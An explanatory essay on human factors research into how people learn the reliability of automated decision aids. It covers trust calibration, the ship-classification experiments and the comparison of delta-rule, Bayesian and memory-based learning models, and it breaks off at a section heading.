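# How people learn the reliability of automated systems, and why that learning can pause under workload

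## What an operator has to learn, and how much evidence it takes

Automated systems advise people in air traffic control, shipping, manufacturing and many other kinds of work, but none is right every time. The people who use them have to learn, largely from experience, how far to depend on them. Researchers in human factors, the field concerned with how people and technical systems work together, have studied this learning since the 1980s. Their experiments examine how people estimate how often a system is right, how that estimate changes as the system succeeds or fails, and how being busy with something else affects it.

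*How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (Strickland, Farrell and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an operator in maritime surveillance. A program monitors and classifies the vessels in her area and alerts her to any that may be hostile. The program is a *decision aid*, an automated system that gives advice a person can accept or reject. Its *reliability* is the proportion of its decisions that are correct in a given setting. If it classifies nine in ten vessels correctly in these waters, its reliability here is 90%, but it may be lower in fog or off another coast. The operator never sees that figure, so she has only a *reliability judgement*, her own estimate of the probability that the aid's next decision will be correct.

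*Trust* is the broader attitude that makes her willing to depend on the aid when she cannot be sure of the result. The reliability judgement is one part of it. In their 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, Lee and See add two other grounds for trust: understanding how a system works and understanding what its designers built it to do. An operator may therefore trust an aid before it has classified a single ship, because the manual explained its purpose. *Reliance* is what she then does with the aid: accepting its advice, delegating the task to it or leaving it unchecked.

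*Calibration* is the match between an operator's reliability judgement, or her trust, and the aid's true reliability. She can trust the aid too much or too little, and Lee and See give an example of each. When the automated navigation system on the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their potential benefit.

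To calibrate her judgement, the operator needs *outcome feedback*, which is information after a decision on whether the aid was right. A patrol boat may radio back that the suspicious vessel was a trawler. Often nobody radios back, and she has to search a register or call the vessel herself. The time and effort this takes is the *information-access cost*. She also has to answer messages and keep a log. Her *workload* is the demand that all these tasks together place on her attention and memory. She is under *time pressure* if she has so few seconds for each vessel that it changes her decisions.

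### Why a correct estimate is not enough

An operator who correctly believes that an aid is 90% reliable still cannot tell from that number alone whether to accept its advice, because the choice also depends on how accurate she is without it. If she classifies 95% of clear radar contacts correctly on her own, she loses accuracy by always deferring to the aid on them. She gains much more than she loses by deferring on blurred contacts, if she would classify only 60% of those correctly herself.

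The seriousness of an error also matters, so it can be sensible to rely little on a reliable aid. Suppose the 90% holds for vessels that the aid marks as harmless, so that one in ten of them is a threat. If missing a threat is more than ten times as bad as sending a patrol, the operator should send a patrol every time, even though she knows the aid's advice is usually right.

People's confidence in themselves can be as badly calibrated as their trust in a machine. Lee and See describe a study in which people had more confidence in their own ability than in an automated system, even though the system was based on their own behaviour and performed exactly as well as they did. Better information about a system also does not necessarily change how people use it. In 1994 Bauhs and Cooke gave users information about an expert system, an early kind of advisory program. *A Systematic Review on Fostering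 Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) reports that the users' confidence in the system's reliability became better calibrated, but their willingness to take its advice hardly changed.

Reliance also tends to change in jumps. *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators’ Reliance on Automation* (Gao and Lee, 2006) models people who can run a process by hand or leave it to an automatic controller. In the model, a person's preference for the controller is the difference between their trust in it and their self-confidence, and they switch only when that difference crosses a threshold. Gao and Lee compared the model with data from 24 people who ran a simulated juice-pasteurisation plant and tended to spend either all of a trial in automatic control or none of it. With such a threshold, a belief can change a lot without affecting behaviour,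 and then a small further change can reverse the behaviour completely.

Circumstances can also keep people from acting on what they believe. Lee and See note that an operator who trusts a controller and intends to use it may not have time to switch it on. Parasuraman and Riley, in their 1997 account of how people use and misuse automation, list trust, workload and risk among the influences on use, and warn that use is hard to predict because these influences interact and individuals differ widely. A researcher therefore cannot learn what someone believes about an aid just by counting how often that person accepts its advice.

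### How much evidence an estimate needs

Even a perfect statistician who saw and remembered every outcome would need many decisions to estimate an aid's reliability precisely. If the aid's true reliability is *p* and its errors are independent, the proportion of correct decisions in a sample of *n* has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a 90% reliable aid and 40 decisions, this is √(0.9 × 0.1/40), or about 4.7 percentage points. The observed proportion will therefore fall between roughly 81% and 99% in nineteen out of twenty such samples. Halving the standard error takes four times as many decisions, or 160.

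Highly reliable aids are hard to tell apart because they rarely make errors, and errors carry most of the information. A 99% reliable aid has about an 82% chance of making 20 correct decisions in a row (0.99 to the power of 20). A 95% reliable aid makes five times as many errors in the long run, but still has about a 36% chance of doing the same. A statistician who initially thought an aid was equally likely to be either one should, after 20 correct decisions in a row, put the probability that it is the better aid at only about 70%. It would take 73 correct decisions in a row before the run was twenty times as likely to come from the better aid as from the worse one.

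These figures assume that the operator learns every outcome. If she hears back about one vessel in four, 40 decisions give her ten outcomes, and the standard error for the 90% aid doubles to about 9.5 points. If she follows up only the advice that looked odd to her, her sample will probably make the aid look worse than it is.

Reliability can also change, usually without anyone announcing it. Strickland and colleagues mention sensor noise, cyber attacks and changes in the weather, which can affect the systems that help air traffic controllers resolve conflicts between aircraft. Suppose an operator has seen an aid make 36 correct decisions out of 40 when its reliability drops to 70%, and it then gets seven of the next ten right. Her average over all 50 decisions is 86%, which is much too high. Her average over the last ten is 70%, which happens to be right, but an estimate from so few decisions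 has a standard error of more than 14 points. The three errors are also weak evidence of a change, because an aid that had stayed at 90% would make three or more errors in ten decisions about 7% of the time.

Any way of weighting past outcomes involves a tradeoff between steadiness and speed. A person who gives old outcomes full weight will be steady but slow to notice a change, while a person who goes by the last few will notice quickly but also respond to noise. The delta rule moves an estimate by a fixed fraction of the gap between the estimate and the latest outcome, and the size of that fraction sets the balance. Slow learning is therefore not in itself a fault. An estimate that hardly moves in 20 decisions may be a good one, so a claim that someone has stopped learning needs a standard for how much the evidence should have changed their estimate.

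### Where the research began

The experiments grew out of work on trust. In 1987 Bonnie Muir presented a model of trust between people and machines that dealt with how users might calibrate their trust in decision aids. Mehrotra and colleagues date extensive research on the subject from about this time. In Muir's model, people first judge whether a machine is predictable, then whether it is dependable, and finally come to have faith in it. She took these stages from research on close personal relationships.

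Experiments have given the order of the stages little support. When Muir and Neville Moray tested it in a simulated process plant, faith was important early on and predictability came last. Lee, Yamani and colleagues repeated that experiment in *Revisiting human-machine trust* (2021) and found that dependability, rather than faith, best predicted overall trust. The more general idea from this early work still stands, which is that trust changes with experience and that researchers can track it over time.

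John Lee and Moray tracked trust over repeated trials in a process-control experiment published in 1992. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) describes the design. Participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant with two pumps and a heater, and could set each to automatic or manual control. They completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days. On trials 26 and 40, the experimenters introduced a fault that kept a pump from responding accurately. Participants rated their trust on a ten-point scale after every trial.

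Trust rose mildly while the pump worked and fell sharply after the faults. Both the fall and the recovery took more than one trial. Lee (1992) reports in his doctoral dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, that the effects of transient and continuous faults spread over several trials. Lee and Moray captured this with a time-series model in which trust after a trial depends on trust after the previous trial, the plant's output and whether a fault occurred. In such a model, a fault's effect is largest immediately and then fades exponentially. Trust did not return all the way to its earlier level. Lee and See suggest this is because an operator who has taken over a pump by hand can no longer see how well the automatic controller would have run it, which also bears on why learning can pause.

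The ratings measured trust on a scale of one to ten, with no probability attached, so they cannot show whether participants revised their beliefs by too much, too little or about the right amount. Participants' actions are also a poor guide. A companion paper, *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process* (Lee and Moray, 1992), examined how operators behaved before severe accidents in the simulated plant. When disturbances spoiled manual control, very few operators switched to the automatic controllers. The others kept control by hand even when this led to catastrophic failure.

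Later studies found a similar fall and recovery in other settings. *The more you know* (Kraus, 2019) reports that trust in an automated car grew during the first interactions, dropped after a malfunction and then returned. The drop did not appear in the condition with high *transparency*, where the system displayed more of what it was doing and why.

Yang and colleagues ran a test with far more failures than Lee and Moray's. Seventy-five people did 40 trials of a picture-recognition task with an aid that was 70%, 80% or 90% reliable, and rated their trust after each trial. Failures moved trust more than successes did. Much of that difference is statistically sound rather than a bias. If someone's running estimate of reliability is 90%, a success (100%) is 10 points from the estimate and a failure (0%) is 90 points from it, so the failure should move the estimate nine times as far. It is harder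 to explain in this way why a failure by the aid lowered trust more when the person's own final answer was also wrong, since the aid was just as wrong in either case.

Lee and See's review organized the early findings into a loop. Experience with a system shapes a person's beliefs about it, and those beliefs shape trust. Trust, along with workload, self-confidence and perceived risk, shapes the intention to rely on the system. In many settings, whether the person relies on it then determines what they experience next. The loop can stall at several points, and an observer may not be able to tell which.

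### Four explanations of an unchanged estimate

Suppose the operator estimates the aid's reliability at "90%" after every vessel for half an hour while the aid gets steadily worse. This looks like a *learning pause*, a period when a person's estimate stays the same even though the system's decisions could have informed it. This pattern may have any of four causes.

An operator may fail to learn how reliable an aid is because she never obtained the evidence. She may have received no outcome feedback and had no time to look for it, or she may have stopped using the aid. Gao and Lee's model distinguishes systems that people can assess without relying on them from systems that they can assess only through use. An air traffic controller can see how the radar is performing even while ignoring what it shows, but people can find out how well a photocopier sorts only by letting it sort. In the model,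 a person's belief approaches the machine's true capability only while information about that capability is available. Otherwise, the belief stays near its last value or moves back towards its starting point, depending on how the modeller sets one parameter. Muir and Moray found that operators monitored automation less the more they trusted it, and Lee found that they monitored untrusted automation more often. An operator who trusts her aid is therefore less likely to see the errors that would lower her trust. An experimenter can test for this cause by recording which information the operator opened.

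The operator may also have missed evidence that was on the screen. For example, a correction might appear beside the aid's last classification while she is on the radio and disappear before she looks back. Lee and See review experiments in which people doing several tasks at once missed failures that people who were only monitoring almost always caught. An experimenter who relied on a log of what was on the screen would wrongly count the missed correction as one she had learned from. The experimenter therefore has to find out what she saw, for instance by asking her whether the aid's last decision was correct.

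In a third case she notices the error but does not change her estimate of the system's reliability. She may put the error down to a freak radar echo that has no bearing on the next vessel. Or she may keep her estimate until enough evidence has built up against it, and then change it all at once; Strickland and colleagues include a model of this kind among those they compare. Of the four causes, this comes closest to a pause in learning in the strict sense, although a person waiting for more evidence may still be counting the errors.

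Finally, the operator's belief may have changed while her reported estimate did not. After 36 correct decisions in 40, an estimate based on the observed success rate would rise from 90% to 90.2% with one more success, or fall to 87.8% with one failure. Anyone who rounds to the nearest five points would still report 90%. People may also keep the same answer because changing it takes effort. Strickland and colleagues cite research suggesting that the sudden steps in some people's probability estimates may come from experiments in which changing an answer took more work than leaving it alone. Busy people have more reason to leave an answer alone, so experimenters who study workload have to rule out this explanation before they can interpret unchanging estimates as a pause in learning.

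## The ship-classification experiments: how estimates follow changes in reliability

Jack Hutchinson, Luke Strickland, Simon Farrell and Shayne Loft, psychologists in Western Australia, studied how people's judgements of reliability change from one outcome to the next. Most earlier studies had asked people about an aid only after a block of several decisions, which hides the effect of any single error. In their three experiments, people classified ships with an aid and estimated its reliability after every ship. The first experiment appeared in the journal *Human Factors*, and the second and third appeared in *Human behavioral response to fluctuating automation reliability* (Hutchinson, Strickland and colleagues, 2022).

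### One ship, step by step

Strickland and colleagues, who later reanalysed the data from all three experiments, describe a task in which the participant sees a chart of the sea with vessels marked as small white circles. On each trial, the program highlights one vessel, and she uses a set of rules to classify it as one of six types, such as a cargo vessel. She states how confident she is, and only then sees the aid's recommendation, which she can accept or reject. The next screen shows her the correct classification, her own decision and the aid's advice. There she also moves a slider between 0 and 100 to answer the question "what is the probability that the automation's next classification will be correct?" She therefore finds out whether the aid was right even when she has rejected its advice, unlike Lee and Moray's operators after they had taken over a pump.

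The slider went back to 50 before each judgement, so repeating an old estimate took about as much effort as giving a new one. In an earlier study by Gallistel and colleagues, the slider stayed where the participant had last put it, so people may have left their answer alone to save effort.

The reset had a drawback, because people's answers tend to drift towards the first number they see. Strickland and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made the estimates look less responsive than people's beliefs were. The pull towards 50 would be strongest when the aid was very reliable, because 95% is far from 50, and would hardly matter when the aid was 55% reliable.

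The aid's errors were unrelated to the features of the vessels, so participants had to learn only its overall reliability. Real aids often fail in recognisable circumstances. Strickland and colleagues give the example of a doctor who knows that an algorithm performs poorly for patients with particular symptoms. She has more to learn than the participants did, but she can better judge when to be careful.

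### The eight groups

Each experiment consisted of short blocks of eight or ten vessels, and the researchers fixed in advance how many the aid would get right in each block. In the 90% phase of the first experiment, for example, the aid classified all eight vessels correctly in one block and seven of eight in each of the other four. The last column of the table gives the proportion it got right over the whole session.

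| Experiment | Group | True reliability, in order | Whole session |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (120 decisions) | High reliability | 90% for 40 decisions, 75% for 80 | 80% |
| First | Low reliability | 60% for 40, 75% for 80 | 70% |
| Second (160 decisions) | Constant | 75% throughout | 75% |
| Second | Start-high | 95%, 55%, 95%, 55%, for 40 each | 75% |
| Second | Start-low | 55%, 95%, 55%, 95%, for 40 each | 75% |
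| Third (160 decisions) | Small drop | 90% for 40, 70% for 40, 90% for 80 | 85% |
| Third | Medium drop | 90% for 40, 50% for 40, 90% for 80 | 80% |
| Third | Large drop | 90% for 40, 30% for 40, 90% for 80 | 75% |

Nobody told the participants that the aid's reliability would change, or when it had changed. In the third experiment only, the instructions said that the aid's past performance indicated a reliability of 90%.

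The participants were 260 undergraduates at the University of Western Australia. Strickland and colleagues excluded 20 who did not seem to take the estimates seriously, because they gave long runs of 0%, 50% or 100% or left the slider at 50 more than half the time. Excluding them was reasonable, but it may have removed a few people who really did stop revising their estimates. These criteria would not have excluded someone who answered 80% all session.

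### How far behind the estimates were

On average, people's estimates moved towards the aid's true reliability, but they lagged behind after a change and did not fully converge on it during the session.

A lag in people's estimates is a fault only if they had enough evidence to detect the change, and the strength of that evidence differed greatly between the groups. A statistician who knew that the aid had either stayed at 90% reliability or fallen to one particular lower figure could compare the two possibilities using the first ten decisions after the drop in the third experiment. In the large-drop group, the aid got three of the ten right, which is about 30,000 times as likely from a 30% reliable aid as from a 90% reliable one. In the medium-drop group it got five right, and the ratio is about 165. In the small-drop group it got seven right, and the ratio is less than five.

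Evidence built up even more slowly in the first experiment. After 40 decisions at the new reliability of 75%, the same statistician would favour 75% over the old figure by about 40 to 1 in the group that had started at 90%, but by only about 7 to 1 in the group that had started at 60%. The participants knew less than this statistician, because they were not told that the reliability would change or what it would change to. A person in the first experiment whose estimate was still some way off after 40 decisions may therefore have been learning quite well, though the same delay after the large drop would be much harder to reconcile with good learning.

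These calculations also show that an improvement can be harder to detect than a decline of the same size. In the first experiment, the aid's reliability fell from 90% to 75% for one group and rose from 60% to 75% for the other, but the group whose aid improved got weaker evidence of the change. Estimates may therefore recover slowly after a bad period even if people hold no grudge against the aid.

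### The pull of the latest outcome

The aid's most recent decision had a large effect on the estimates. People rated the aid higher just after it had been right and lower just after it had been wrong, which psychologists call a *recency effect*. A person who weighted every outcome equally would show very little of this effect late in a session, because after 100 decisions one more outcome changes the average by less than a percentage point.

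Strickland and colleagues point out that a recency effect is useful when reliability can change, for instance after a cyber attack on a system that had long worked well. In the ship task, though, the aid was slightly more likely to be right after an error than after a correct decision, because the number of correct decisions in each block was fixed. Suppose the aid gets six of eight vessels right, in random order. The chance that its next decision in that block is correct is six in seven (86%) if it has just made an error, and five in seven (71%) if it has just been right. A participant who worked out that the number was fixed should have raised her estimate after an error, but on average people lowered theirs. This was understandable, since they had no particular reason to suspect a fixed number. It does suggest that people already had the habit of following the latest outcome and did not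 learn it from the aid's behaviour.

The timing of the question may have strengthened the effect, because participants moved the slider while the aid's latest success or failure was still on the screen. An operator asked about the aid an hour later might be less influenced by its last decision.

### The lasting effect of a bad period

Older outcomes also affected people's estimates. Hutchinson and colleagues found that a period of low reliability still lowered estimates after the aid had become highly reliable, an effect they describe as durable.

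Simple averaging would produce something similar. In the large-drop group, the aid was right 75% of the time over the session, so a person who weighted every outcome equally would finish with an estimate of 75%, although the aid had been 90% reliable for the last 80 decisions. In the second experiment, the same person would finish at 75% in all three groups, while the aid's reliability in the last phase was 95%, 75% or 55%, depending on the group.

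But equal weighting cannot also explain the strong recency effect. People responded sharply to the last decision but were still influenced by errors from much earlier. Both effects are hard to explain with a single rate of forgetting, which helped to decide between the learning models that Strickland and colleagues fitted to the same data.

### What a stated figure did

The instructions in the third experiment gave people a figure of 90% for the aid's reliability before they had seen it do anything. They seem to have discounted it. Strickland and colleagues' favoured model can be used to infer each person's initial estimate from their answers. The average initial estimate was 77%, 80% and 84% in the three groups given the figure, and ranged from 58% to 78% in the other five groups, which were given none.

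The effect of being told the aid's reliability is hard to estimate with confidence, because everyone in the third experiment was told, so the comparison is between different experiments. The starting estimates are also inferred from the model, and they seem to reflect some of what people learned early in the session. In the first experiment they were 78% for the high-reliability group and 58% for the low-reliability group, although neither group had any information about the aid beforehand. Strickland and colleagues found that the model slightly exaggerated the difference between these groups on the first vessel.

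Research outside automation has found that people respond differently to a stated probability than to the same frequency when they experience it themselves. Strickland and colleagues expect that this *description–experience gap* may apply to automation too. If so, printing an aid's reliability in a manual would not have the same effect as letting people work with the aid.

Hutchinson and colleagues report that estimates in the second and third experiments did not match the aid's initial reliability. This is consistent with *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, which reports that people often underestimate good but imperfect aids, possibly because they expect machines to be flawless and so overreact to their errors. The ship data show little sign of that expectation. People who expected a flawless aid should have started near 100%, but even those who had heard the figure of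 90% appear to have started well below that. The slider's return to 50 could also explain some of the underestimation.

### Why accepting advice is a different measure

Hutchinson and colleagues also found that people were more likely to accept the aid's advice when their estimate of its reliability was higher than their confidence in their own classification. This supports the idea behind Gao and Lee's model, in which the choice depends on the difference between trust and self-confidence. However, after people had experienced low reliability, their estimates and their acceptance rates diverged.

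One reason to expect such gaps is that a person can accept advice without depending on it. In the ship task, participants chose their own answer first, and the aid often recommended the same one. A participant might classify 80% of vessels correctly and accept the advice only when it matches her own answer. If her errors are unrelated to the aid's, she will accept about 72% of the recommendations from a 90% reliable aid and about 42% of those from a 50% reliable one. Her acceptance rate drops by 30 points even though she pays no attention to the aid's record, so a researcher who inferred her beliefs from her behaviour would wrongly conclude that she had noticed the decline in reliability.

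### When reliability changes gradually

In the ship experiments the aid's reliability changed abruptly. *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (Holland, Perry and Neyedli, 2024) describes an earlier experiment by Rittenberg and colleagues in which reliability changed gradually. Over 300 trials, one group worked with an aid that improved from 50% to 100% reliable, and another with an aid that declined from 100% to 50%. Trust fell steadily in the group with the improving aid, even though their performance improved along with it. Trust also fell in the other group.

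These participants had less evidence about the aid's reliability than those in the ship task. They judged whether a picture of blue and orange squares was mostly blue or mostly orange, and the mixture was 51 to 49, so they could not easily check the aid by eye. Nobody told them afterwards whether they or the aid had been right. The group whose aid improved may therefore have lacked evidence of the improvement. The aid's poor start also seems to have mattered, since trust did rise with reliability in a further group, whose aid started at 70%.

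Holland and colleagues repeated the experiment with a direct measure of how people used the advice. Each participant first gave their own answer, then saw the aid's recommendation and gave a final answer. The researchers counted how often people switched to the aid's answer when it differed from their own, so that advice matching a decision already made did not count as advice followed. They also asked people every ten trials how much they agreed with the statement "I can trust the automated detection system".

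Among the 80 people in the analysis, trust did not change significantly in either group. Switching tended to become more common as the aid improved and less common as it declined. The evidence for this is modest because neither trend was significant on its own, although the two differed significantly from each other.

Reliance appeared to follow the aid's reliability, while reported trust did not change. This does not show that people had learned about the aid without reporting it, because switching can change for another reason. Someone who gets 70% of the pictures right unaided will be wrong in only 30% of her disagreements with a 50% reliable aid, but in all of her disagreements with a perfect one. If she tends to feel less sure of her wrong answers, she will switch more often with the better aid, even if her opinion of it has not changed.

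In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, Holland and Neyedli (2025) tested whether a lack of feedback could explain why trust stayed flat. They gave 80 people the correct answer after every trial. Contrary to their expectation, trust did not follow the aid's reliability. The group that started with a reliable aid trusted it more throughout, and neither group's trust changed over the six blocks, although the aid's reliability changed by 50 points.

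Holland and Neyedli suggest that people who begin with a good aid form a favourable view early and then stop looking critically at how it performs. That could be right, but the experiment did not establish whether participants took in the feedback. Participants also answered a vaguer question than the one in the ship task. A person can lower her estimate of an aid's reliability from 90% to 80% and still agree just as strongly that she can trust it.

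The two lines of research also differed in other ways. Participants in the ship experiments were students who faced sudden changes in reliability and gave an estimate after every decision. Holland and Neyedli recruited people online, changed the aid's reliability in steps of ten points and asked about trust every ten trials. Any of these differences could explain why only one set of judgements changed.

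These participants' trust ratings stayed flat even though they had full and free feedback and no second task. So flat ratings from busy people in another experiment would not by themselves show that workload stopped them from learning. To show that, the experimenter needs a comparison group that does the same task without the extra work and whose ratings do change.

### Learning in easy conditions

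Errors in the ship task were also easy to notice, because the correct classification appeared next to the aid's advice. In other settings, an error may be subtle, or a person may have seen the aid make only a few decisions. *The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* (2026) examines how sensitive and how well calibrated people's estimates are when their exposure to a decision support system varies and when its errors are more or less noticeable. Estimates can be sensitive but poorly calibrated. For example, a person who puts a 70% reliable aid at 55% and a 90% reliable aid at 75% is sensitive to the difference between them but underestimates both by 15 percentage points.

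The ship participants had other advantages over most operators. They learned the outcome of every decision immediately and without effort, and their only task was to classify vessels. They also had to estimate the aid's reliability each time, which may itself have kept them thinking about it. An operator at work may go for days without anyone asking her how often her aid is right, and she may not have a precise figure in mind.

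People in these experiments always received feedback and had no competing tasks. On average, their beliefs about reliability did change, but late and incompletely. Because the delay occurred even under these conditions, a similar delay in a busy control room would not be enough to show that workload had caused it.

Strickland and colleagues think that operators whose attention is stretched by a heavier workload may stop tracking the aid's performance and rely on their earlier judgement of it, because the information is not worth the effort of obtaining it. They describe this as "essentially pausing learning". They also suggest that experts with long experience of an aid and confidence in its reliability have less reason to keep checking it, unless something notable happens. Both ideas are proposals for future research, since none of the three experiments gave people a second task or made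 them work for their feedback.

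## Seven learning models and a no-learning baseline, compared on the same data

The suggestion that busy operators pause their learning depends on how they learn the rest of the time. Strickland and colleagues compared seven mathematical models of that learning, using the estimates that 240 students gave in the ship-classification experiments. Each model takes the aid's successes and failures in order and gives the estimate a person should hold after each one. An eighth model, in which people learn nothing, served as a baseline.

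The researchers fitted every model to each participant separately, choosing the settings that best matched that person's answers. They coded a correct decision by the aid as 1 and an error as 0, and converted the estimates to the same scale, so 80% became 0.80. All eight models also allow for random noise in the answers, so someone whose belief stays at 0.80 might answer 74% for one vessel and 85% for the next.

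### Counting every outcome equally

The *beta-binomial model* treats a person as a statistician who assumes that the aid has one true reliability that never changes. Wang and colleagues applied a model of this kind to trust in automation in 2018. The person's belief is a beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible she finds each possible reliability between 0 and 1. Two numbers, *a* and *b*, set the starting curve. They work like decisions she remembers from before the session, *a* of them correct and *b* of them wrong. After *C* correct decisions and *E* errors, her estimate is the mean of the updated curve:

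*r* = (*a* + *C*) / (*a* + *b* + *C* + *E*)

If *a* is 8 and *b* is 2, her estimate starts at 0.80. After 36 correct decisions and four errors, it is 44/50, or 0.88. One more correct decision would raise it to 0.882, and one more error would lower it to 0.863.

Those last two figures are only two points apart. After *n* decisions, the estimate is 1/(*a* + *b* + *n*) higher if the latest outcome was a success than if it was an error. With these settings, the difference is nine points after the first vessel, two after the 41st and 0.6 after the 160th. Therefore, no choice of *a* and *b* can produce a strong recency effect late in a session.

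Equal weighting also makes the model respond more slowly to a change the more decisions an operator has seen. If the aid got 950 of its first 1,000 decisions right and then 10 of the next 20 wrong, her estimate would fall only from 95% to 94%. This happens because the model assumes that reliability never changes. A Bayesian model can instead allow for changes, and it would then give old outcomes less weight.

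### Moving part of the way towards each outcome

As a formula, the delta rule is:

*r*ₜ = *r*ₜ₋₁ + α(*x*ₜ − *r*ₜ₋₁)

Here *x*ₜ is the latest outcome, 1 for a success or 0 for an error, and the learning rate α is the fraction of the gap between the estimate and that outcome by which the estimate moves. If α is 0.1, an estimate of 0.80 rises to 0.82 after a success and falls to 0.72 after an error. The person does not need to remember individual decisions, because her current estimate summarises them.

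Each new outcome multiplies the weight of everything before it by 1 − α. An outcome from *i* decisions ago therefore has a weight of α(1 − α)ⁱ, and after *t* decisions the starting estimate has a weight of (1 − α)ᵗ. An outcome loses half its weight over about 23 further decisions at a learning rate of 0.03, and in fewer than two at a rate of 0.38.

The beta-binomial model is a delta rule whose learning rate shrinks with experience, because the *n*th outcome moves the estimate by 1/(*a* + *b* + *n*) of the gap between the estimate and that outcome. A constant learning rate, α, preserves the recency effect. However long the session has lasted, the estimate after a success is exactly α higher than it would have been after an error.

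But α also determines how fast the person forgets. It has to be 0.15 to produce a recency effect of 15 points, and then outcomes from more than 20 decisions ago have a combined weight of only 4%. Errors from much further back still influenced the students. Strickland and colleagues found that the delta rule fitted reasonably well overall but understated the effect of the latest outcome. When they raised the learning rate to match that effect, the rule no longer fitted the slower changes in people's estimates.

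### Why errors move an estimate further than successes

Under the delta rule, an error moves an estimate *r* down by α*r*, and a success moves it up by α(1 − *r*). An error therefore has *r*/(1 − *r*) times the effect of a success. This ratio is 9 at an estimate of 0.9, as already mentioned, and 4 at 0.8. The effects are equal at 0.5. Below that, when people believe the aid is usually wrong, a success should have the larger effect, which a simple bias against errors would not predict.

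Yang and colleagues collected trust ratings after each picture-recognition trial, which allow a rough check. On a scale from 0 to 100, a success by the aid raised trust by 1.2 to 1.9 points on average, and a failure lowered it by 3.7 to 5.0. The size of the change depended on whether the person's own first and final answers were right. In two comparisons that held those answers constant, failures lowered trust 2.6 and 3.1 times as much as successes raised it.

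A delta rule would produce ratios of that size if trust was between 72 and 76. By the last trial, average trust was 57 in the group whose aid was 70% reliable, 74 in the 80% group and 82 in the 90% group. The ratings therefore look much like the output of a delta rule with a learning rate of about 5%.

However, other processes could produce similar ratios. Once a rating has levelled off, its falls must cancel out its rises. If the aid is right four times in five, the average fall must be four times as large as the average rise, whatever process produces the ratings. The delta rule also predicts that people who trust an aid more will have larger falls and smaller rises. Yang and colleagues found that the aid's reliability had no significant effect on the size of the adjustments, although the three groups may not have differed much in trust early in the session.

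### Two estimates at different speeds

The *two-kernel delta rule* lets a person respond strongly to recent events without losing track of older ones. She keeps two estimates that start at the same value and follow the delta rule, a slow one with a low learning rate and a fast one with a high learning rate. She normally answers with the slow estimate. When the two differ by more than a threshold, she takes this as a sign that the aid has changed and answers with the fast estimate.

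The following illustration uses a slow rate of 0.03, a fast rate of 0.38 and a threshold of 0.35. These are the average fitted values for the group in the first experiment whose aid began at 60%. The starting estimate of 0.80 is arbitrary.

| The aid's decision | Slow estimate | Fast estimate | Difference | Reported estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any decision | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.000 | 0.800 |
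| Error | 0.776 | 0.496 | 0.280 | 0.776 (slow) |
| Error | 0.753 | 0.308 | 0.445 | 0.308 (fast) |
| Success | 0.760 | 0.571 | 0.189 | 0.760 (slow) |

After the first error, the difference between the fast and slow estimates is 0.280, below the threshold of 0.35, so the person reports the slow estimate and seems to have barely reacted. The second error pushes the difference above the threshold, and her answer falls by 47 points. The success then brings the fast estimate back up towards the slow one, and her answer returns almost to where it was.

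She updated both estimates after every decision, though an observer who saw only the last column might think that she ignored the first error, overreacted to the second and then forgave both. A reported figure can therefore barely move while someone is learning a good deal, and a sudden jump in it does not show that the learning was sudden.

A person with a lower threshold of 0.10 would report the fast estimate all three times, giving 0.496, 0.308 and 0.571. The average thresholds in the eight groups ranged from 0.15 to 0.35, but an average can combine people who switch constantly with people who almost never do.

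The slow estimate's low learning rates, which averaged between 0.01 and 0.04, also help explain why estimates did not fully catch up with changes in reliability. In 40 decisions, the slow estimate moves about 70% of the way to a new reliability at a rate of 0.03, but only about a third of the way at a rate of 0.01.

### Recalling single cases

Three of the models assume that people keep no running estimate and instead recall past decisions when asked for a figure. In one of these models, a person recalls a single decision, or her initial belief, which determines her answer. Recent decisions are more likely to come to mind, with probabilities that match the weights in the delta rule. If she recalled and averaged many decisions, her answers would be almost the same as under the delta rule. Because she recalls only one, her answers can vary widely from one vessel to the next.

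In another memory model, the person bases each answer on either the aid's latest decision or its average over everything she has seen. A fitted probability determines how often she uses each.

In the *contingent sampling* model, she looks for earlier moments that resemble the present one. If the aid has just made a correct decision followed by an error, she recalls the other times that happened and estimates the aid's reliability from what it did next. This would work well if the aid's errors followed a pattern. In the ship task, the aid was slightly more likely to be right after an error. Someone using this strategy would therefore tend to raise her estimate after an error, whereas the students generally lowered theirs.

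### Waiting until the estimate looks wrong

The last learning model comes from *The perception of probability* (2014), by Gallistel and colleagues. Strickland and colleagues call it the "if it ain't broke" model, because a person who follows it keeps her estimate until she has enough evidence that it is wrong.

After each outcome, she checks how well her current estimate fits what she has seen. If the evidence against it passes a threshold, she uses a statistical test to judge whether the aid's reliability has changed. If the test supports a change, she marks when it happened and estimates reliability only from the outcomes since then, counting them as in the beta-binomial model. Otherwise, she reconsiders the last change she marked and may decide that it never happened. She also learns how often changes tend to occur.

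Holding an estimate this way could take as much attention as changing it, because she still has to keep track of the outcomes.

In the no-updating baseline, her belief is a single constant for the whole session, and all variation in her answers is noise.

### How the comparison worked

A model with more adjustable settings will usually fit better, even if it is only fitting noise. The *Bayesian information criterion*, or BIC, corrects for this by charging for each setting:

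BIC = *k* ln(*n*) − 2 ln(*L*)

Here *k* is the number of settings, *n* is the number of answers and *L* is the probability of the person's answers under the model with its best-fitting settings. A lower BIC is better. With 160 answers, adding a setting lowers the BIC only if it makes those answers more than about 13 times as probable.

Apart from the noise setting that all eight models share, the no-updating model has one setting, the delta rule has two, the two-kernel rule has four and the change-point model has six. To get a better BIC than the no-updating model, the two-kernel rule therefore has to make a person's 160 answers about 2,000 times as probable. That averages only about a 5% improvement per answer, but the two-kernel rule might still not achieve it for someone who learned very little.

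Strickland and colleagues added up the BICs within each group to find the best model for that group. They also identified the best model for each person, and counted the result as conclusive if the evidence favoured that model over its nearest rival by at least 3.2 to 1. This threshold is quite low, so some people may be in the wrong category.

### The two-kernel rule wins, but not for everyone

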